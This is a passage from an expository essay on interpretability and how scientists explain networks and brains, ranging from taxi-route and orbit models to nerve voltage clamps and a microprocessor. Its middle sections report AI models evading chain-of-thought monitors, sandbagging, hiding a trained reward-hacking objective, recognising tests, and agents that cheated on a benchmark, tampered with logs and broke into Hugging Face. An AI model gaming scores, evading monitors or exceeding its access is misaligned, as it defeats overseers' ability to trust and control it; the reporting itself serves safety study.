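Vafa and colleagues had also read the taxi's position from the models' activity, but a model might hold such information without using it. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by editing the activity. They replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would have reached the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of trials when they used the patterns of random intersections.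 The activity also represented the streets, though less completely. For 76.6% of streets, after an intersection's pattern and a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other.

The model can make illegal turns despite having such a good map because the patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of its activity and overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that intersection. The rides used to draw the map made this more likely because half of them began 32 or more moves from the destination, while the training rides typically began nine moves away.

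A model's score on the compression test also depends on how hard the rest of the journey is, not only on whether the model recognises that two routes have reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the model's activity correctly indicated the shared intersection after both routes, yet the model failed the test on 94 pairs. When they moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model still recognised that the routes had reached the same place.

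Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the rides in the detour test still failed after this repair.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. These models probably failed the behavioural tests because they lacked a good map, whereas the random-walk model failed because it could not always locate its position on one. Poor scores on the compression test could not distinguish between these causes, although the random-walk model's much better scores for distinction and detours suggested a difference.

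Part of the disagreement is about definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the map only if it can produce all the legal routes and no others, so the random-walk model fails whatever it represents internally. That is the right standard for someone who wants to rely on the model's directions, but someone who wants to repair the model needs to know that the map is already there. Training can also improve the behaviour. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several steps ahead improved compression on the shortest routes but slightly worsened distinction.

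### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained that shape by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet orbiting a sun, both accounts give the same path, so a network's predictions of that path cannot show whether the network calculates forces or fits ellipses.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

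They then tested its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule a system tends to adopt when generalising from a few examples. They gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy if it already used something like Newton's law to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted strength of the force. The correct formula is

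F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as its inputs.

Models that play Othello, a board game, took a less drastic shortcut. When such a model was trained further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one, which was all that its original task of predicting legal moves had required. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model also grouped intersections with the same legal moves, but that it had a detailed map too. Such grouping therefore does not show that a model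 lacks a world model.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. The codes were random at first, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and a weighted sum of the numbers in a learned code predicted the interval's position with an R² of only 0.86. Such imprecision about position makes it hard to calculate the distance between objects.

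Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the actual coordinates and added noise during training, which made the networks less sensitive to small errors in their earlier predictions. They then varied how many positions each network could use at once, and measured how accurately a weighted sum of its internal activity estimated the force or the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
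| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Two successive positions are enough for Newton's method, since they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. A hundred make it possible to fit an ellipse, as Kepler's method requires. The networks given more positions also predicted better over long periods, so choosing the most accurate predictor would have meant choosing Kepler's method over Newton's. These measurements show which quantities are easy to read from the networks' activity but, unlike the edits to the taxi model, they don't show that the networks use those quantities.

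### Asking a model how it works

Unlike a neuron or a route planner, a language model can also describe its own methods, but that description is an output and needs checking like any other.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. But the traced computation used two different sets of steps. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other found its last digit from something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together these give the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

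Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and propose that the models add by rotating it. The proposed rotation is like turning a dial marked 0 to 9. A pointer that starts at 6 and moves forward nine marks stops at 5, the last digit of 15.

Claude described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used. The model could have learned this description from the many written explanations of arithmetic, without any access to its own computation. The tracing has uncertainties, including whether other internal explanations would also fit, but the school method is a poor match for what the researchers found.

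Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model takes it as input while producing the rest of its output, so it can be part of the computation. It can still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the circuit study, describes an example in which Claude started from the result that a calculation was supposed to reach and produced steps that led to it.

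Researchers now measure how useful a model's written reasoning is for catching misbehaviour. A *monitor*, which can be another language model, checks the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. The model is *monitorable* to the extent that its reasoning contains the evidence the monitor needs. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a 2025 OpenAI study applied 13 evaluations of monitorability to leading models and found them "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors given the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the models' actions, and longer reasoning usually helped.

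OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's distinction between ordinary tests and adversarial tests, which give the model an incentive to evade the monitor. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

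Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Greater control makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, because a model that can leave something out when instructed could also leave it out for other reasons. Researchers, including several at OpenAI, warned in 2025 that written reasoning was a "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

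None of this shows that Astra behaves worse than Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned with its developers' intentions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to spot. For ordinary tasks, less misbehaviour is the more natural explanation, because the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But the less a model's reasoning reveals, the harder it is to rule out misbehaviour that went unnoticed. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

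### Searching for a hidden objective

An *alignment audit* is a search for objectives that a model's developers did not intend. To test whether such audits work, researchers need a model whose objective they already know, just as Han and colleagues needed networks of known architecture in place of a brain. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

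Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training and are meant to imitate human judgement. They invented 52 biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, however inappropriate, and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They first trained the language model on artificial articles, memos and chat logs that presented these biases as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases and trained it not to admit what it was doing.

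The model had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models favour. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it also began to exploit the other five biases, which it had only read about, as well as new ones. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which claimed that reward models favour text formatted as computer code. They then asked an unrelated question about solar panels, and the model put part of its answer in that format.

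Marks and colleagues call such a tendency an objective if the model's behaviour is consistent with pursuing it in many settings, including ones absent from its training. This definition refers only to behaviour, so experiments like these can provide evidence that a model has an objective without showing whether or how the model represents it.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

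The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success is not clear evidence for white-box methods. All three succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. Some found these documents with *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's activity down into simpler patterns, while others got the model to reveal secret information through aggressive questioning. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning could have replaced them. In a real audit, the training data may not describe the objective this plainly.

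The experiment also involved only one black-box team, and the teams differed in size and experience. The black-box team's failure shows that the objective was not obvious from conversation, but a different black-box team might have found it, especially since the follow-up work included a black-box method that gets information by making the model answer as a character other than its usual assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model so that others can try.

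Later work has given encouraging results for both approaches. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' output probabilities for the next word to find words that fine-tuning has made more likely. Applied to a model with 52 hidden biases of this kind, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. "AI" also ranked near the top, which pointed to the theme that the biases share. The method needs no access to weights or training data, but an ordinary customer may have neither the output probabilities nor a second model for comparison.

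Researchers have built a white-box tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. In an automated auditing test, AI agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. They could succeed without the training data, so internal access can help even when no revealing document is available. But these two results come from different tests, so they don't show which approach would do better on the same model with the same time and money.

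### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, such as an implausible story or an opportunity to misbehave that seems too convenient. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the results may overstate how well it behaves otherwise, and adding more tests of the same kind will not correct this.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it may recognise one without writing so. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a tool that translates internal activity into sentences revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this down. Making prompts more realistic and studying records of ordinary use both help, but a rare kind of behaviour may never appear in either.

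An even harder case is a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 600 trillion years. Like the lamp that goes dark after a thousand presses, this example shows that such hidden behaviour is possible, but not that any given model has it. The behaviour would be much easier to detect if the model also showed other signs of it.

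### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on ExploitGym. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

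Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack.

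METR inferred the motive, judging that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scoring program worked rather than at stealing the answers. The agents' written reasoning and messages are relevant evidence because the agents wrote them as they acted, rather than afterwards for investigators. But written reasoning can be incomplete, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

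This motive also does not determine what the agents would do elsewhere. They might have had a general tendency to seek high scores by any means, or a narrower habit of attacking scoring programs. A reader commenting on another investigator's personal account, published in Planned Obsolescence, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. The agents also did not all act alike. One refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

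Marks and colleagues could separate a general objective from a set of habits because they had controlled the training and held some of the biases back. OpenAI's investigators had no such experiment. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would have to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. METR estimates this could take weeks or months.

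## Adding knowledge of the inside

In some systems, an experimenter can hold one internal quantity constant and measure how the rest of the system responds. Physiologists did this with nerve fibres in the 1940s. Their results explained how a spike arises and travels, but researchers took decades more to identify the physical parts that carry the current.

### Holding the voltage still

A nerve fibre has a voltage across its membrane, the thin layer between the inside of the cell and the fluid around it. During a spike, charged atoms called ions cross the membrane and change the voltage, and the voltage in turn changes how easily ions can cross. Because each affects the other, researchers cannot tell from a recording of an ordinary spike which change caused which.

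The *voltage clamp* breaks this loop. In *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon*, Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952) describe applying it to the squid's giant nerve fibre, which is about half a millimetre thick. They pushed two silver wires, each a fiftieth of a millimetre across, two or three centimetres down the inside of the fibre. One wire measured the voltage. An amplifier compared this voltage with the level they had chosen and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. The method built on similar work that Cole and Marmont published in 1949.

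The total current through the membrane is

I = C·dV/dt + I_ion,

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes, and I_ion is the current that the ions carry. While the clamp holds the voltage steady, dV/dt is zero, so the measured current is the ionic current.

When the experimenters switched the voltage to a level like that during a spike, the current flowed first inwards and then outwards. They suspected that sodium carried the inward part and potassium the outward part. To test this, they replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and the inward part disappeared (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025, *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*). They then subtracted the remaining current from the original to get the sodium current. The subtraction assumes that no other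 current matters, which turned out to be nearly true of the squid fibre.

The clamp also ruled out a mechanism that the experimenters had originally favoured, in which each sodium ion crosses the membrane on a negatively charged carrier molecule. When the voltage changed as it does during a spike, the carriers would first move inwards, with or without sodium, and their negative charge would register as an outward current. An inward current would begin only after carriers had released their sodium inside the fibre and returned to the outside. The records showed no outward current as large as this mechanism required. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, therefore rejected this version but allowed that sodium might cross on some other kind of carrier.

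They then looked for equations to describe the currents. For potassium they used

g = ḡn⁴, dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where g is the conductance (how easily potassium crosses), ḡ is its largest possible value, n lies between 0 and 1, and α and β depend only on the voltage. One can picture four particles that must all be in the right place before potassium can cross. If each is in place half the time, the conductance is (½)⁴, or a sixteenth of its maximum. But the number four came from fitting curves, not from counting anything. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, and Hodgkin and Huxley decided that the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

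Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from clamped fibres and then calculated what an unclamped fibre would do. Without further adjustment, the equations predicted the shape, size and speed of the spike fairly accurately, although they overestimated how much potassium crosses the membrane each time. This was a much harder test than fitting recorded spikes. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, because very different equations would probably have done as well. They concluded only that fairly simple, voltage-dependent changes in permeability are enough to explain the spike.

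Evidence about the physical parts came from other kinds of experiment, which Catacuzzeno and colleagues review. The poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current and leaves the potassium current alone. Tetraethylammonium does the reverse, which suggests that the two ions use separate routes. When the physiologist Clay Armstrong applied a modified version of tetraethylammonium to the inside of a fibre, the potassium current started normally and then died away. This would happen if the molecule entered an open pore and plugged it, and Armstrong argued that a carrier could not produce the same effect.

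Hodgkin and Huxley had also realised that their charged particles should produce a tiny current of their own as they moved. They looked for it without success, but others recorded it about 20 years later. Recordings from single channels and X-ray images of their structure eventually confirmed that the ions pass through pores in proteins, and none of this evidence came from fitting the spike more closely.

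### A microprocessor as a test case

Han and colleagues checked their methods on networks of known architecture instead of the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had earlier tried several standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed its circuits under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches.

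A simulation built from this wiring diagram ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. It ran too slowly for anyone to play them, so the processor's "behaviour" was ten seconds of each game starting up.

In a *lesion* study, an investigator damages one part of a system and sees which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and counted a game as broken if its first picture never appeared.

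| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as adders, that any program can use, but a researcher who took the results at face value might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts one number from another while it starts. A transistor that matters only for subtraction would then seem specific to Donkey Kong until someone tested a fourth game that also subtracts.

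The effect of a lesion also depends on the kind of damage. In Ashby's relay circuit x(x̄ + y), the x̄ contact never carries current. Cutting it out leaves xy, so the circuit works as before. Jamming it shut gives x(1 + y) = x, so the circuit no longer depends on relay Y. This useless contact can therefore seem either irrelevant or essential, depending on how it is damaged.

Redundant parts cause a different error. If two parts can each do a job alone, removing only one has no effect, even though the system needs at least one of them. In brains, healthy regions can also take over the work of damaged ones.

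Jonas and Kording think that lesions would reveal more if the processor repeated a single operation, such as one sum, throughout the experiment. Researchers can rarely arrange this in animals, because almost any behaviour uses many brain functions at once.

Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning to brightness. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's rate of spiking with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some responded most at one particular brightness. None of the paper's five examples is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, a transistor that switches on often whenever a bright title screen appears will seem tuned to bright pixels, whatever its function.

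To study connections, the researchers averaged the switching in each of five areas of the chip, much as an electrode outside the cells picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The areas included the decoder, which translates instructions, and the registers and accumulator, which hold numbers. The researchers then used *Granger causality*, in which X "causes" Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y.

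| Inference from the activity | On the real chip |
| --- | --- |
| The decoder affects the status bits | True |
| The registers affect the accumulator | True |
| In Donkey Kong, the two parts of the decoder communicate | False: they work independently |
| In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | False: it does |

Without the circuit diagram, no one could have known which of these to believe. The false link in the decoder may come from a shared signal, just as hidden inputs create false connections between neurons.

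Other methods found real features of the chip that explained little. One method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These patterns do not show that the chip carries out instructions, or how it adds. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

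Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is unlike a brain, but many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. A small team designed the processor, and its transistors are identical and predictable. Brains evolved, and they contain hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random and typically have thousands of times more inputs than a transistor.

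This reply is stronger for lesions than for tuning. Lesions may be more informative in a brain, because large brains have more specialised parts and losing a whole brain area is quite different from losing one transistor. Misleading tuning, however, can arise in any system where two things happen to vary together. The study shows that standard methods can give tidy, misleading results, but it cannot show how often they do so in neuroscience.

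*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes these networks as a test system that is closer to the brain. Their units work roughly as neurons do, and some trained networks predict real neural activity. Researchers can also record and alter every unit. This approach has already cast doubt on a popular measure, how sharply units are tuned to particular stimuli. Networks with sharply tuned units do not necessarily perform better, and sometimes perform worse.

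Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, because a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. Lindsay instead proposes that researchers use a tool to form a hypothesis about the network, then design a new experiment to test it. But an experiment can support a wrong hypothesis if the right one predicts the same result.

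### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski used a test system that resembles a real brain circuit and has a known mechanism. When the scene around a young zebrafish drifts, the fish swims along with it to keep its position. Other researchers had simulated this reflex using findings from real fish, and given the simulated fish a body, eyes and water to swim in. The modelling task was to predict the activity of 36 units in three groups.

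| Group | Units | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early pretectum (a visual area) | 8 | Each smooths one visual signal over time |
| Late pretectum | 24 | Combine the early units' signals, with no memory of their own |
| Command neurons | 4 | Slowly build up a signal that controls swimming and turning |

The early units respond five times more slowly while the fish is swimming, which filters out the visual motion caused by its own tail beats.

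The data consisted of 400,000 samples, one per millisecond, from four patterns of motion. Both eyes saw outward motion in one pattern and inward motion in another. In the other two, the eyes saw opposite motions. Lueckmann and colleagues used three patterns for fitting and ordinary testing and kept the fourth for an out-of-distribution test.

A language model wrote the candidate models as short computer programs. Each program took the units' latest activity, the visual signals and whether the fish was swimming, and predicted the activity one step later. Repeating this 256 times produced a 256-step forecast. The search scored each program on the familiar patterns, then had the language model modify an existing program, favoring those that scored well or had rarely been modified before. The search could produce up to 500 programs.

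One search could use any structure. A second also received information about the circuit's layout, including a map of which early units connect to which late units. The table compares the errors of the best-scoring program from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1.

| Error | Free search | Search with the layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predicting the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
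| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Response to an impulse, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Response to an impulse, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The program that the free search found was almost perfect on familiar patterns and much better than standard forecasting methods, but its error was more than 2,000 times larger on the new pattern.

To compare connections, the researchers calculated

J_ij = ∂(next activity of unit i) / ∂(present activity of unit j),

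which is the effect on unit i of a tiny change in unit j. The connection error combines the differences between these numbers in the program and in the true circuit. Having the layout reduced it more than 30-fold. For the impulse test, they started with one unit or all of them fully active, removed the visual input and watched the activity die away. The layout reduced this error more than fivefold.

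The free program largely missed the effect of the early units on the late ones. Instead, it made the late units depend on their own group's past activity, although the real late units have no such memory. This mistake is easy to make because the circuit changes slowly. An early unit moves by at most 1% of its range in one step, so the late units that follow it usually change little too, and their previous activity predicts their next activity very well. The program then needs only small corrections, which it can learn from any signals that happen to vary together in the three familiar patterns.

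Results for the 50 best programs from each search suggest that the out-of-distribution test is useful but not sufficient, because a program can do fairly well on a new pattern even when most of its connections are wrong. In the free search, the program that was most accurate on familiar data was unusually bad on the new pattern, with about 17 times the median error of the 50, which was 0.008. Yet the median connection error of those 50 was still 7.58, compared with 0.34 for programs that had the layout.

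Someone who ranks models by their forecast errors can reject the correct one if it is missing an important input. When the researchers removed the visual signals from the true circuit's equations, its forecasts were worse than assuming that every unit would stay at its last value. Without input, the activity in the equations died away, while in the data the moving scene kept it going.

The layout revealed part of the answer. The map covered 192 possible connections between early and late units and showed which ones existed, but not their strengths or whether they excited or inhibited. The instructions to the language model also included the order of the three groups, the visual signal for each early unit, and the fact that swimming changes how those units respond. They also specified that the late units do not depend on their own past, a dependence the free program had wrongly included. Because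 the second search received all these hints together, the comparison doesn't show how much the map contributed by itself.

The search still had to find the signs and relative strengths of the connections. It found them, but it did not recover the true equations. The real early units follow a simple smoothing rule, but the program used a small network with two layers of 128 units instead.

The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers could observe all 36 units and every relevant input. They leave missing units and noisier recordings to future work. A wiring diagram is also not always enough to recover the synaptic strengths. In simulations by Prinz, Bucher and Marder, circuits with the same connections but very different synaptic strengths produced nearly the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder compared only the order and timing of bursts, whereas the zebrafish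 search had to match every unit's activity at every step, under three stimuli.

### Wiring diagrams of real animals

Studies of real wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, also suggest that knowing the connections helps. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes an artificial network built with the mapped connections of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The researchers did not know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they set these by training the network to detect motion. The activity of the trained network's units agreed with many earlier recordings from flies.

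Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They simulated pairs of networks with identical synaptic weights but different neuronal properties, and found that the networks' activity could differ greatly. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove this ambiguity.

For example, when a single neuron excites itself, its activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), like the self-exciting pattern in a line attractor. Here τ is the time constant without feedback, and the feedback λ is gw, where w is the strength of the neuron's synapse onto itself and g is the neuron's *gain*, or how strongly it responds to a given input. If the connectome gives w = 0.5, the time constant is τ/(1 − 0.5g).

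| Gain g | Feedback gw | How long activity lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2τ |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 10τ |
| 2 | 1 | It never fades |

The same wiring can therefore produce a brief response or a permanent memory. An image of the synapse doesn't show the gain, but an experimenter who knows w and τ can calculate it by watching the activity fade once.

In the fly study, the training task probably supplied some of the information that would otherwise have to come from recordings, since a network whose cells responded too slowly could not detect motion. In the extreme case of the microprocessor, the wiring diagram was enough for a complete simulation because engineers already knew how each transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists usually don't know this about neurons.

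### Rival explanations of a visible network

In an artificial network, a researcher can read all the connections, record every unit and change any of them. To test a proposed mechanism, researchers often run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with activity from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they edited the taxi model's signal for its position. Such tests can refute explanations that fit the outputs perfectly, but more than one explanation may pass them.

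In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They found several incompatible explanations that passed the usual tests. Different groups of units could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm could fit the same network.

A network with four hidden units is enough to show how this can happen. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it has to output 1 only when they differ. It contains two routes from input to output:

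counting route = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

comparing route = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The counting route adds the inputs and cancels the result if both are 1. The comparing route subtracts each input from the other. Each route gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The final unit switches on if the outputs of the two routes add up to more than ½.

A network may have two routes to the same answer, one that counts and one that compares. A researcher who removes the comparing route finds that the network still answers everything correctly, and may conclude that it works by counting. A colleague who removes the counting route instead can conclude just as confidently that it works by comparing. Although both can see every weight, their experiments show only that each route is sufficient, not that the network relies on that route alone.

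Rival explanations can imply different ways to control a network. Someone who believed the counting explanation and wanted to stop the behaviour would disable the counting route, but the behaviour would continue. This is an objection to the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network.

More thorough tests would resolve this example. Removing either route alone leaves the behaviour intact and removing both stops it, so a complete explanation has to include both. With four units, a researcher can quickly test all 16 combinations of keeping or removing each one. With a hundred units there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so researchers studying larger networks have to choose which ones to test.

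Some rival explanations also differ only in wording. If a unit switches off only when a and b are both 1, one researcher may say that it signals "not both", and another that it signals "both" by switching off. These are two descriptions of the same step, like Moore's machines with renamed states. The counting and comparing explanations differ in substance, because they predict different results from removing a particular unit.

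It is unclear how serious the problem is in large networks. An explanation of a large network usually has to match more varied behaviour, so fewer candidates should fit. But a large network also contains far more groups of units that could supply candidates.

Researchers also disagree about whether to try to explain networks in terms of individual units. *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* argues that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile. Its examples come from networks that control eye movements, whose hidden units carry only fragments of signals. It suggests that individual units become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex, and that scientists may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

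Lindsay is more hopeful. There may be no satisfying account of every trained network, but it seems reasonable to expect some description shorter than a full list of its weights and activity. Lindsay argues that if researchers fail to find one even with full access, neuroscientists should take that as a warning about their own goals.

Other researchers prefer to describe a network by its architecture, the goal of its training and its learning rule. Such a description can explain why the network came to perform a task, but it doesn't determine how a particular network performs it. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a network with the same architecture, goal and learning rule, and some still relied on different cues.
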